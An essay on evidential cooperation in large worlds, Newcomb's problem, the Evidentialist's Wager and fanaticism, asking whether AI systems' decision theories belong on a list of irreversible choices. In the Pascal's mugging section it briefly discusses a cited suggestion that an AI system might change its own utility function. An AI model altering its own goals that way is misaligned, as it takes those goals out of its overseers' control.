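The game can also be set in a universe so large that most of its inhabitants can never exchange a signal. Some of them presumably think about such problems much as we do but want different things. In Oesterheld's example, an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with very little suffering left. She can gain 1 unit for her own cause, or produce 100 units for agents who value things like art, science and flourishing societies. An art lover, too far away for either to learn what the other does, lives in a world full of interesting things and could easily relieve a lot of suffering there. If the two reason alike,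 one's generosity is evidence that the other is generous too.

ECL differs from acausal trade between agents who predict each other. Two agents who each cooperate only if the other does can get stuck in a loop, because each has to work out the other's decision first. Researchers have found ways out of the loop for some computer programs that can read each other's code. ECL avoids the loop because the agents' resemblance already links their decisions. Oesterheld therefore thinks humans can already act on ECL, while other writers usually discuss acausal trade only for superintelligent AI.

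The help doesn't have to be mutual either. A civilisation may have reason to help agents who can do nothing for it, because its generosity is evidence about the generosity of others who can help it but whom it cannot help. It can safely exclude only agents who never cooperate on these grounds, because no cooperator loses anything if others do the same.

### When cooperation pays

Suppose that cooperating costs an agent 1 unit and yields 3, which the other participants share equally. There are *N* participants. If each of the others cooperates with probability *q*, she can expect to receive

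(*N* − 1) × *q* × 3/(*N* − 1) = 3*q*.

Let *d* be the amount by which her own cooperation raises *q*, compared with her defecting. On the evidential reckoning, cooperating changes her expected payoff by

3*d* − 1,

so it pays when *d* is greater than one third. If a similar agent is 80% likely to match whatever she does, *d* is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and she gains 0.8. Under causal decision theory (CDT), *d* is zero, because nothing she does affects the others, and she simply loses 1.

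A threshold of one third seems high for strangers in another part of the universe, and increasing *N* doesn't lower it, since *N* cancels out. Yet Oesterheld argues that weak correlations are enough if there are many agents. If one agent's cooperation makes each of a billion others one percentage point more likely to cooperate, she can expect 10 million more cooperators.

The two results fit together once we count the distant agents who share her values. Her choice is evidence about them too, and they also pay the cost of cooperating. Suppose that *K* agents hold each set of values, and that each cooperator's 3 units go in equal parts to the other sets. Suppose also that she cares about her values everywhere, not just at home. If her cooperation raises the chance of cooperation by *s* among those who share her values and by *d* among everyone else, her values gain

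3*Kd* − 1 − (*K* − 1)*s*.

With *K* = 1 this is the earlier formula, and a *d* of 0.01 is far too small. With *K* at a billion, *d* at 0.01 and *s* at 0.02, her values gain 30 million units and lose about 20 million, so her own single unit hardly matters. In a very large universe, the policy therefore benefits her values only if *d* is more than a third of *s*. If *s* is 0.05, the same policy produces a net loss of about 20 million units.

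This makes one objection more serious than it first looks. If our decisions resemble only those of near-copies of ourselves, who mostly want what we want, then *d* is tiny compared with *s*, and no number of agents will make up for it. Oesterheld is sceptical because a decision theory can serve almost any goal. He points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky and the essayist Brian Tomasik both reject purely causal reasoning but have very different values. That makes it plausible that *d* is well above zero, but it doesn't establish the ratio of *d* to *s*.

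If the argument works, it also calls for much more than a token gift. With perfect correlation and symmetrical positions, an agent should give up 1 unit whenever that yields anything above 1 for someone else's values. Oesterheld concludes that all the cooperators should maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions,

*u*\* = λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ.

The weights are hard to choose because multiplying an agent's utility function by 100 changes none of her choices but gives her 100 times the influence on the sum. Philosophers and economists dispute how to put different people's utilities on one scale. Engineers who permanently built such a sum into an AI system would also be fixing an answer to that dispute.

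### How well each assumption is supported

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) could belong on a list of irreversible AI-era choices only if five things are true. The universe must be very large. Many of its inhabitants must reason as we do. We, or our successors, must be able to learn something about what those inhabitants value. Causal decision theory (CDT) must be the wrong guide in such cases. And the choice must become fixed during the AI transition.

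The assumption that the universe is large is empirical and has the best support. Oesterheld cites the physicist Max Tegmark, who wrote in 2003 that a spatially infinite universe was the simplest and most popular cosmological model. Other theories would also imply a large population, such as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which between 10% and 50% of physicists accepted in a handful of tentative polls. Any one of these would be enough, though no other civilisation has been observed. An infinite universe also creates a problem, because if its total value is already infinite, it's unclear how any act could increase it. Oesterheld admits that infinities cause severe complications. He doesn't offer a solution, but expects one to preserve most of the conclusions.

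Whether other agents reason as we do is partly an empirical question and partly a philosophical one. The evidence from humans is mixed. When Hofstadter played his game with friends and colleagues, 14 defected and 6 cooperated. Some of the cooperators had other motives, including one who didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector.

A prisoner's dilemma experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky is more encouraging. Participants defected 97% of the time when they knew that the other player had defected, 84% when they knew that the other had cooperated, and 63% when they didn't know. Someone who considers only causes should defect in all three cases. An evidential reasoner has more reason to cooperate in the third, where her choice is still evidence about the other player's. But the standard explanation is that the participants were irrational, and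 Oesterheld himself leans towards thinking that people lack strong acausal intuitions in everyday life. He infers that those who take acausal reasoning seriously don't correlate strongly with the average person.

The relevant population is therefore agents who have thought about ECL or something like it, and nobody has measured *d* for them. Oesterheld gives a reason not to worry much about negative correlations, where one agent's cooperation would make others less likely to cooperate. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree. More generally, among *n* agents, the average covariance between two agents' choices (a measure of how much they vary together) can be as high as ¼ but cannot fall below −1/(4(*n* − 1)), which is almost zero for large *n*.

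Later work has turned to AI. The EA Forum's *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* page lists *ECL with AI* (2023) by Lukas Finnveden, whom Nguyen describes as being from Open Philanthropy. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of the literature includes companion pieces on whether our choices are analogous to those of AI systems and whether we can benefit the values of distant AIs. If AI systems end up controlling most of the resources in the universe, our resemblance to other evolved creatures matters less than our resemblance to the AIs those creatures build. A human's choice to cooperate after reading philosophy may be weak evidence about what a system that learned to bargain through training would do.

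What distant agents value is an empirical question, but nobody can check the answer directly. Oesterheld suggests inferring it from how evolution and culture shape values. The inference may not need to be precise, because a gift that doesn't suit one civilisation's values may still suit another's. But no gift from us could benefit some agents. He imagines a species that cares only about its own members and could not exist under our laws of physics. He also imagines a queen who wants only paperclips and a king in another universe who wants only staples, each with a hundred tons of steel. Any steel that one ruler uses for the other is an equal loss to that ruler's own goal, so they have nothing to gain from trade.

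He has a fallback for people who doubt that we can guess anyone's values. We could make sure that future AI systems cooperate and leave the guessing to them. We would need to know less now, but the argument would depend more on how those systems make decisions.

### What philosophers say about Newcomb's problem

The fourth assumption is philosophical, and there is survey data on it. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers about Newcomb's problem. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 31.19% accepted or leaned towards taking one box. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post that breaks down the same data, gives 39% for taking both. Roughly 30% gave some other answer, but this figure is approximate because respondents could endorse more than one option.

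These percentages cover the 1,071 people who answered. The other 714, or 40% of the sample, skipped the question or weren't familiar enough with it. So a large minority of professional philosophers offered no view on the main test case for acausal reasoning, which makes it less surprising that policymakers don't have one.

Specialists lean much further towards CDT. Among 48 decision theorists, 21% (about 10 people) chose one box and 73% (about 35) chose two. If we treat them as a random sample, the margin of error is roughly 13 percentage points, so the two-box majority is clear despite the small sample.

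Anyone who generally defers to experts should therefore take CDT seriously and be wary of building ECL into anything. But the survey doesn't show why most specialists favor two-boxing. Careful study may reveal that it is correct, or people who already find the causal argument compelling may be more likely to enter the field. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers don't claim that their figures are a guide to philosophical truth, because it isn't clear that philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

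The figures are also an imperfect measure of support for ECL, because a one-boxer may trust a predictor with a 99% record and still think her resemblance to distant aliens provides no useful evidence. The 31% is therefore probably closer to an upper limit on support for ECL among those who answered than to an estimate of it.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem* quotes Nozick's 1969 remark that nearly everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they divided almost evenly and each half thought the other was being silly. The figures show that half a century of argument has not produced a consensus. An inventory author shouldn't count on philosophers to settle the matter before anyone builds advanced AI.

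### The case against cooperating, and the reply

A causalist can object that, whatever the distant agents do, the cooperator ends up 1 unit worse off than if she had kept her resources. Her gift makes her expect more generosity from them but doesn't cause it, and on this view it is a mistake to give up resources just to raise her expectations.

Causalists use cases like the smoking lesion to argue that this reasoning is a mistake. Oesterheld discusses Yudkowsky's version, in which a gene makes people chew gum and also causes fatal throat abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers die. Chewing gum lowers the death rate in both groups, but chewers die more often overall because most of them have the gene. Causalists object that cooperating to get better news about distant civilisations is as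 foolish as refusing gum to get better news about one's genes.

Oesterheld's main reply is that the two correlations have different sources. The gene influences the choice from outside the agent's reasoning. If distant agents cooperate, they do so because they follow the same reasoning, which has only one output. Some decision theories, including functional decision theory, therefore recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating.

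He adds that even evidential decision theory (EDT) may recommend chewing gum. People in the study presumably chewed because they felt like it. Someone who has read the study and uses EDT to decide has a different reason, so her choice tells her little about her genes.

This second defence is risky for ECL. If knowing her own reasons makes her choice uninformative about her genes, a causalist can ask why it doesn't also make the choice uninformative about distant agents. Once she sees where her reasoning is heading, she knows what similar reasoners will probably conclude, and cooperating gives her no further evidence. The evidentialist can answer that her reasoning isn't finished until she decides, so she can't have this evidence in advance. This answer works better for an agent who is still undecided than for one who already knows what she will do. The reply about the source of the correlation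 avoids the difficulty, but it faces the same unsolved problem as functional decision theory, which is how to work out what depends on an agent's reasoning.

Comparing payoffs wouldn't settle the dispute. If someone cooperates with an exact copy of herself and gets the larger payoff, a causalist will say that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that she could have had more by defecting. Yudkowsky has pointed out that the rival theories agree about what follows from the act someone performs but disagree about what would have happened if she had acted differently.

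Even someone who accepts causal decision theory may have a small stake in acausal cooperation, since the theory gives agents reason to commit in advance to how they will act in future dilemmas. Oesterheld notes that if the many-worlds interpretation is right, near-copies of such an agent come into existence all the time as the universe branches. A commitment to cooperate made today would cover those copies, but not the civilisations that already exist elsewhere.

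### What the AI transition could fix

The last assumption matters most to an inventory of irreversible choices. Nguyen has several reasons for thinking that decisions about acausal cooperation cannot wait.

If humans lose control of AI, they can make it more cooperative only before that happens. As Nguyen says, this is true by definition. It sets a deadline for influencing AI but doesn't show that the influence would be worth having.

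She also thinks that the decision theory an AI-powered humanity converges on is "arguably path-dependent". She doesn't argue for this at length, but elsewhere in the post she too worries that developers, or the contractors who rate a model's answers, might build in their own assumptions unintentionally. Oesterheld likewise observes that an AI system's decision theory may result from choices about its architecture, without anyone writing it down. Nguyen proposes experiments on current models, for instance to test whether a model's stated attitudes to decision theory carry over to its stated choices in concrete situations. She warned in 2024 that language models were quite bad at decision theory and that she didn't expect much transfer.

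Her most distinctive reason is that an AI-powered civilisation might learn too much too quickly. She explains it with two people, Alice and Bob, who may each lose all their money. They can agree beforehand that if only one of them is ruined, the other will share. But if Alice finds out her own fate first, she will accept the deal only if she is about to be ruined, so Bob will refuse if he knows she has looked. Ordinarily Alice might look in secret. Nguyen says there are good reasons to think this cheating would be very hard to hide from an acausal partner, though she doesn't give them.

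Oesterheld describes a version of this problem for ECL. In the twenty-person game, a postal worker with an excellent record of predictions tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice then gives her almost no evidence about theirs, so she defects. The others have all heard similar predictions and reasoned the same way, which is why so many defect. An AI system that modelled distant civilisations in detail before settling its policy could end up in the same position, and it couldn't easily unlearn what it had found.

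An updateless agent would still cooperate, because it would follow the policy that looked best before the postal worker spoke. If future AI systems can become updateless after learning such information, learning it early does no lasting damage. Nguyen finds the view that true information can never harm a rational agent somewhat plausible, but "not convincing enough to bet on". Whether this danger is irreversible therefore depends on the same kind of dispute in decision theory that made the entry controversial.

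### Omit the choice, or list it as one not to fix early?

Disagreement about decision theory would be a good reason to leave out an entry that said "build ECL into AI systems". Oesterheld warns that if the reasoning behind ECL is wrong, an AI that directly cares about extraterrestrial values would be much worse than one that has ours. He would rather have an AI work out the cooperation for itself, because it could then correct our mistakes and stop giving resources away if it discovered that nobody else exists.

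Nguyen takes a similar position, even though she tends to think more acausal cooperation would be good. She writes that people barely understand acausal interactions and may never find an objectively correct decision theory. She would rather make future AI better at reasoning about these questions than push it towards particular answers.

A simple calculation supports her. In the earlier case, *d* is 0.6, so cooperating gains 0.8 if a non-causal theory is right and loses 1 if CDT is right.

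| Policy | 30% chance that a non-causal theory is right | 70% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Fix cooperation now | −0.46 | +0.26 |
| Fix refusal now | 0 | 0 |
| Leave it open and get it right later | +0.24 | +0.56 |

Leaving the choice open is the best option in both columns, and would be at any level of confidence short of certainty. The more evenly someone is split between the theories, the more she has to lose by fixing either answer. The calculation assumes that gains and losses are comparable across theories, that someone later finds the right answer, and that waiting does no harm. If the uncertainty never goes away, a decision-maker needs some other way to handle it.

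Waiting carries some risk because of what an AI system might learn in the meantime. It would be safer for AI systems to think about decision theory before they investigate what distant agents do. Developers won't get this advice from a list that omits the subject.

Nguyen describes three ways of making AI wiser: preparing it for difficult philosophy in general, improving its reasoning about particular topics, and steering it directly towards particular views. She thinks general preparation would achieve the most but is the hardest to do, while steering is the easiest. She regards steering as a last resort, but a company in a hurry may well start with it.

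None of this makes the entry urgent. If someone gives each of the five assumptions a 60% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all five hold is about 8%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a person can doubt every assumption and still put the combined chance well above negligible. Someone who gave each assumption a 20% chance would get about 0.03%, and might reasonably spend their time on something else.

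The Center on Long-Term Risk hosted some of the original research on ECL but says that ECL is not currently one of its research priorities. The page where it says this gives no reason. Nguyen began a report on the case for making future AI systems practise ECL but abandoned it, at least temporarily. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog post *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, which uses an older name for ECL, a proponent says the idea is tricky to explain, which makes it hard to get feedback on whether the reasoning makes sense. Some of the uncertainty about ECL may therefore exist because few people have examined the argument, and not only because the argument is difficult.

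An inventory author has a good reason to leave this choice out if she expects AI systems to remain correctable on it for a long time, because it would then be reversible. But if she expects early systems to pass on whatever decision procedure they happen to acquire, she has a reason to include it, even if she thinks CDT is probably right.

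## The Evidentialist's Wager and the charge of fanaticism

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) claim in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruist who is unsure which decision theory is right should typically do what evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends, even if she is much more confident in causal decision theory (CDT). On their view, acausal cooperation can matter to someone who thinks CDT is probably right, and not only as a mistake for AI developers to avoid.

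"The Evidentialist's Wager" uses a version of Newcomb's problem with medicine in place of money. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a highly reliable predictor forecast that the agent would take only box B, and is otherwise empty. Whatever the predictor has done, taking both boxes saves one more life than taking box B alone, so a causal decision theorist takes both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an evidential decision theorist expects to save 9.9 lives by taking only box B and 1.1 by taking both. The choice therefore makes a difference of 8.8 expected lives if EDT is right and one life if CDT is right.

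For someone with only 1% credence in EDT, that difference is too small to favor one-boxing. Weighted by her credences, one-boxing gains 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives and loses 0.99 × 1 = 0.99.

But the universe is probably so large that many others face similar choices and think about them in a similar way. If EDT is right, her choice is evidence about theirs, and an altruist cares about the lives they save too. If CDT is right, these people make no difference to her decision because she can't affect them. One-boxing becomes the better bet once their choices multiply the stakes under EDT by 11.25. Eleven exact copies of her would be enough. If her one-boxing raises the probability that each of the others one-boxes by only one percentage point, 1,025 of them would be needed. MacAskill and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives, so about one in ten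 trillion of those people would have to face a comparable choice.

Suppose that a policy of cooperating with distant agents gains 1,000 units if EDT is right and loses 1 if CDT is right. With 1% credence in EDT, the expected gain is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 and the expected loss is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. A person who is 99% sure that the policy is a waste should therefore adopt it. The same holds at any credence in EDT above about 0.1%.

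The argument raises the stakes of whatever EDT recommends, and EDT may not recommend cooperation. If an agent's choices correlate mostly with those of near-copies who share her values, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a net loss for those values, and a larger population makes it more important to refuse.

### Hedging between decision theories

The Wager works only if people should hedge, giving some weight to a theory they think is probably false when much more is at stake if it is true. MacAskill and colleagues give three arguments for hedging.

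In the first case, box A is always empty, and box B holds $1 million if the predictor forecast that the chooser would take only box B. A causal decision theorist is indifferent, since also taking an empty box changes nothing. Someone with 90% credence in CDT and 10% in EDT has nothing to lose by taking only box B and perhaps a lot to gain, so it seems clear she should. But if she ought simply to follow the correct theory, and that theory is CDT, both choices are equally good.

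The second argument is that the better choice seems to depend on the stakes. Suppose the opaque box may hold a million doses of the cure and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Most people would presumably leave the gum. Now suppose the transparent box holds a million doses for certain, and the opaque box, if full, holds another million and the gum. Here it seems better to take both. EDT recommends one box in both cases and CDT recommends two in both, so neither theory alone can explain the switch. MacAskill and colleagues also report a study, run with others, in which participants were more likely to one-box when more was at stake according to EDT.

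For the third, suppose a book arrives from the year 10,000 with a conclusive proof of the correct decision theory, and it costs $5 to read. Under EDT, reading it and then one-boxing is worse than one-boxing straight away, and the same is true of two-boxing under CDT. But with several lives at stake, not paying seems reckless.

The first and third arguments show at most that uncertainty about decision theory should sometimes influence a choice. Someone could use EDT as a tie-breaker and pay for the book, and still refuse to follow a theory they give 1% credence over one they give 99%. Only the second argument directly supports trading off stakes against credence, and it depends on intuitions about a million lives that may not be reliable for 10¹⁶ lives.

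The wager also faces an infinite regress. Combining two decision theories requires a second-order rule, but a person can be unsure about that rule too, and about any further rule for handling that uncertainty. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge. They assume it has a solution and defend the conditional claim that people who ought to hedge should generally follow EDT.

One rival second-order rule is to act on whichever theory one finds most credible. This makes the Wager irrelevant to anyone who favours CDT, but it is hard to accept in close cases. A person with 51% credence in CDT and 49% in EDT would take the stick of gum, even though she thinks there is a 49% chance that this is as bad as giving up a million lives.

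Another way to resist is to give EDT no credence at all. One forum post makes this argument in its title, *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives the wrong answer, we should not give it any credence*, and uses XOR Blackmail as the problem. A homeowner hears that she may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A trustworthy predictor writes that he has sent the letter only because either she has termites or she will pay him $1,000, but not both. Paying would prove that she has no termites, so an EDT agent pays, even though paying doesn't affect whether she has them. One reader replied that this standard might leave no decision theory with any credence unless the test excluded unfair problems. Even if the objection to EDT succeeds, it doesn't defeat the Wager, because MacAskill and colleagues extend their argument to functional decision theory, which refuses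 to pay.

### A common scale, and twins who do the opposite

Hedging requires a way to compare the stakes under each theory, which is notoriously difficult in ethics. If one moral theory permits killing one person to save five and another forbids it, nothing in either theory determines how many units of value under the first equal one unit under the second. MacAskill and colleagues argue that decision theories are easier to compare because EDT and CDT disagree only about which probabilities to use. A life saved is worth the same under both, so both can use the same value function.

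This seems right, but it could look like a way of rigging the result. Suppose we compare total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, with average utilitarianism by treating their stakes as equal in a world with one inhabitant. In a world of a billion, the total view then has a billion times as much at stake and always wins. The reply is a case in which a shared scale favours CDT. An agent can take one or both of two boxes, and the money will go to an effective charity. The first box holds $10,000. The second holds $20,000 if a 99% reliable predictor forecast that she would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Her evil twin faces the same choice with half the money and will give what he gets to an organisation that undoes the charity's work. The stakes for CDT are $10,000. For EDT they would be $9,600 without the twin, but his perfectly correlated choice halves them to $4,800.

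So the comparison of stakes doesn't favor EDT by definition. But MacAskill and colleagues also say that such cases are rare, and that in a large universe EDT will nearly always have more at stake. The evil twin case therefore does little to answer the objection that one theory overwhelmingly outweighs the other.

There may also be agents who tend to do the opposite of what she does. If they exactly balanced the correlated agents, the two groups would cancel out and CDT would determine her choice. MacAskill and colleagues reply that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence, and that she should expect more people to resemble her than to oppose her unless she has some reason to think she is special. If her opposites were in the majority, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, and the stakes would still be higher under EDT than under CDT.

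Oesterheld, one of the paper's five co-authors, has argued elsewhere that the average correlation in a large group can't be far below zero. But this doesn't rule out a single contrarian, so a decision-maker still needs grounds for thinking she isn't one. The last part of the reply preserves only the conclusion that people should follow EDT. If nobody knows which kind of agent is more common, nobody knows what following EDT involves. Someone compiling an inventory could then state that the stakes are vast, but not which policy is better.

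An infinite universe strengthens the argument but makes the options harder to compare. It would contain infinitely many copies of the agent, and the total number of lives saved would be infinite whatever they chose. One way to compare the options is to draw larger and larger regions around the agent and prefer the act with more expected value in every region beyond a certain size. As the regions grow, the stakes under EDT increase without limit while those under CDT stay fixed, so any credence in EDT above zero is enough to favor the act EDT recommends. This method has a serious drawback, since moving the same people to different places, with nobody better or worse off, can reverse its ranking of the options. MacAskill and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion about infinite worlds to people who are unwilling to leave most of those worlds incomparable.

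### Pascal's mugging and Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

An argument that works for any credence above zero resembles Pascal's wager, which holds that people should worship God because the possible reward is infinite and the sacrifice is small. Critics of such reasoning often use a finite version. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom with Pascal's mugging, in which someone threatens an astronomical harm unless the victim hands over a modest sum. The victim thinks the threat is almost certainly empty, but the harm is so large that paying has the higher expected value.

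In the paper's example, a stranger tells an AI system whose only goal is paperclips that he controls the universe and will destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless he gets some resources. Suppose the system gives this a probability of 10⁻¹². If the threat concerns 10¹⁵ paperclips, the expected loss is 1,000 paperclips, and the system should give up anything worth less than that. If it hesitates, the stranger can threaten a larger number of paperclips.

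Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of vast value can outweigh a certain but modest good. Most people consider the mugging a reason to reject it, but Wilkinson (2020) argues in *In defense of fanaticism* that rejecting it is worse than accepting it. He imagines a donor who can spend $2,000 on bednets, which would certainly prevent one death from malaria, or on speculative research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making an enormous amount of valuable life possible. A fanatic funds the research if that amount is large enough.

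Wilkinson identifies four problems with refusing to be fanatical. Someone who refuses must turn down trades that look attractive. She must either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability determine her rankings. Her rankings will depend on remote events that she can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. And she will often fail to rank a gamble the way she knows she would after learning more, no matter what she learned.

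He doesn't think fanatics have to pay muggers. In a comment on his EA Forum post *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging, etc.?*, which is about the paper, he accepts Pascal's wager for moral decisions. But a mugging requires another agent acting strategically, and he suspects that a richer decision rule for such situations would avoid it. He admits that he has no concrete proposal.

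His distinction matters for acausal commitments. A distant agent might make a threat to exploit anyone who gives in, which is much like a mugging. ECL is different because correlated agents aren't trying to extract anything, and nobody can raise the stakes by naming a bigger number.

### A trilemma, and the cost of ignoring small chances

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why fanaticism is hard to avoid. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one giving 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the chance of winning by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, her ticket is for 10⁵⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she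 dies that night.

She has three possible responses, all unattractive. She can accept that the last ticket is better than the first, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness and which is nearly the same as fanaticism. She can insist that at some point even a vastly larger prize doesn't justify a slight extra risk, which they call timidity. Or she can deny that if each ticket is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first. Tarsney (2026) notes in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that an opponent of fanaticism can always reject the intuition that every swap is worthwhile, citing Bottomley and Williamson's *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024).

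The most natural way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how good the universe can be. But then the value of helping people here depends on what has happened elsewhere. If civilisations in distant galaxies have flourished for long enough, the universe may already be close to the limit, and greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would count as a trivial gain. Someone who adopts a limit to avoid thinking about distant civilisations would therefore have to think about them anyway.

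Reckless people have a different problem. To them, any chance of an infinite payoff outweighs every finite payoff. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. They can build a finite utopia or spend their resources looking for a way to achieve infinite value. If they are reckless, they will probably keep looking until they are completely certain there is nothing to find, which may never happen.

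A more direct remedy is to ignore very small probabilities, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. The simple form of this rule fails because nearly any outcome is improbable when described in enough detail. For example, a 50% chance of ten happy years consists of countless exact ways those years might go, each with a probability below the threshold. Someone who ignored all of them would treat the chance as worthless.

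Beckstead and Thomas describe an improved version, tail discounting, which sets aside the best and worst outcomes of each option up to some small total probability and uses them only to break ties. It doesn't depend on how finely one divides the outcomes, but it is still timid. Tarsney adds that it leaves people open to a series of trades that predictably makes them worse off. And if the chance of human extinction is well away from both 0 and 100%, a tail discounter will still sacrifice as much for a tiny reduction in that chance as someone who maximises expected value.

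Tarsney shows that a rule strong enough to prevent this leads to circular preferences. Suppose someone always prefers a sure benefit of a certain size to a one-in-a-thousand shift in probability, however much is at stake. She has a gamble with 1,000 equally likely results. By her rule, adding one such benefit to every result while taking 1,000 from the first is an improvement, because the loss affects only one chance in a thousand. She would also prefer to make the same change for the second result, the third and so on. After 1,000 steps, every result has gained and lost 1,000 benefits, so she is back at the original gamble even though she preferred each step to the one before.

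Tarsney concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes between the extremes, and argues that the choice of attitude often matters less in practice than it seems to, because everyone is already uncertain about large amounts of value that they can't affect. His earlier paper *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) develops this idea using stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Someone who relies on dominance alone may choose either 10 units for certain or a gamble with a 99% chance of 9 and a 1% chance of infinity. But if she is uncertain enough about the value in the rest of the universe, many gambles with a higher expected value become dominant, and she has to take them. Gambles that depend on sufficiently small probabilities don't become dominant.

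These remedies are themselves decision-theoretic commitments. The paper about the paperclip system suggests that an AI might change its own utility function to make itself immune to muggers. If its successors inherited the change, a quick fix for one kind of exploitation could determine how a civilisation weighs every long shot afterwards. Lists that exclude decision theory miss this choice, which could matter even if no distant civilisation exists.

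### Are the probabilities tiny, or only low?

A credence of 1% to 10% in a decision theory is far larger than the 10⁻¹² in the mugging. It may be too low, given that about a fifth of the decision theorists in the 2020 PhilPapers survey chose one box. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introductory essay, compares a charity that saves one life for certain with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The simple example of the Wager uses almost the same numbers. Some people would choose to save the one life for certain, but a person can prefer the gamble without being a fanatic.

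The comparison is imperfect. If many donors each take an independent 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, about one in a hundred will succeed, but if many people cooperate because they have 1% credence in EDT, either all of them have a good reason or none of them does. The argument that maximizing expected value gives good results on average over many bets therefore doesn't apply here.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) provides terms for distinguishing low credences from tiny ones. Roughly, a rule for combining moral theories is *k*-fanatical if theories with a combined credence of *k* can determine the decision when their stakes are high enough. It is Pascalian if this is true for every *k*, however small. At 1%, the Wager needs a rule that lets a 1% credence determine the decision, but the rule doesn't have to be Pascalian.

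The most obvious way to hedge, maximising expected value across theories, does have this problem. Beckstead and Thomas prove a related result. Suppose a person handles her uncertainty about theories of value by maximising expected utility, and always considers one option at least as good as another if it is at least as good according to every theory she takes seriously. If she has any credence in a reckless theory, her own preferences must be reckless. They regard this as a possible objection to handling uncertainty that way. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, accepts the conclusion and argues that people who are unsure about fanaticism should mostly behave like fanatics.

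Someone who accepts the Wager but refuses the mugger therefore needs a rule that hedges at a probability of 1% and stops hedging somewhere before 10⁻¹². Such rules exist, but they have the drawbacks of timidity. This is a real difficulty for defenders of the Wager, but no worse than the one facing anyone who buys insurance and refuses the mugger.

The probability that matters to an inventory is also smaller than the credence in EDT, because several other things have to be true as well. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, criticises longtermists who defend a doubtful claim about the far future by saying that even a 1% chance of it would be enough. Longtermists hold that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now. Thorstad argues that most strong claims about the future must have very low probabilities because they exclude each other,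 and that each further appeal to a "nontrivial" chance lowers the product of the probabilities. For an inventory, that product includes the credence in EDT as well as the probabilities of the empirical claims.

Thorstad also argues that anyone can name a scenario with enormous stakes. For example, if someone says that distant agents may reward cooperation, a sceptic can imagine others who punish it, and adding up imagined scenarios won't show which is more likely. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad had criticised, replied that people reasonably differ about which claims are implausible to begin with, so Thorstad can't assume that his own starting point is correct and make everyone else argue for theirs.

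Each is right about a different part of the acausal case. A 1% credence in EDT reflects a long dispute among specialists, so anyone who puts it at one in a billion needs to justify that figure. Claims about what distant agents do have no comparable support, so anyone who wants to act on them needs to justify them first.

### Would the objection remove other entries too?

At 60% each, the five assumptions behind ECL have a combined chance of about 8%, and at 20% each, about 0.03%. Suppose that listing the subject has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing what some developer builds. Multiplying by that gives overall chances of about 1 in 13,000 and 1 in 3 million. These numbers are only illustrative, but we can compare them with thresholds that Thorstad collects. The Marquis de Condorcet recommended ignoring probabilities of around 1 in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel 1 in a million,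 and the philosopher Bradley Monton 5 in 10¹⁶.

Thorstad also quotes an estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If the chance is proportional to the money, a $10,000 donation has a 1 in 10 billion chance.

| Bet | Chance of making the difference | Condorcet | Borel | Monton |
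|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing ECL, 60% for each assumption | 8 in 100,000 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Listing ECL, 20% for each assumption | 3 in 10 million | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| $1 billion against AI catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 | Borderline | Counts | Counts |
| $10,000 against AI catastrophe | 1 in 10 billion | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |

No threshold in the table reliably excludes acausal cooperation while keeping work on AI catastrophe. Someone's attitude to fanaticism affects the result less than how pessimistic she is about the five assumptions and whether she considers one donor's contribution or society's.

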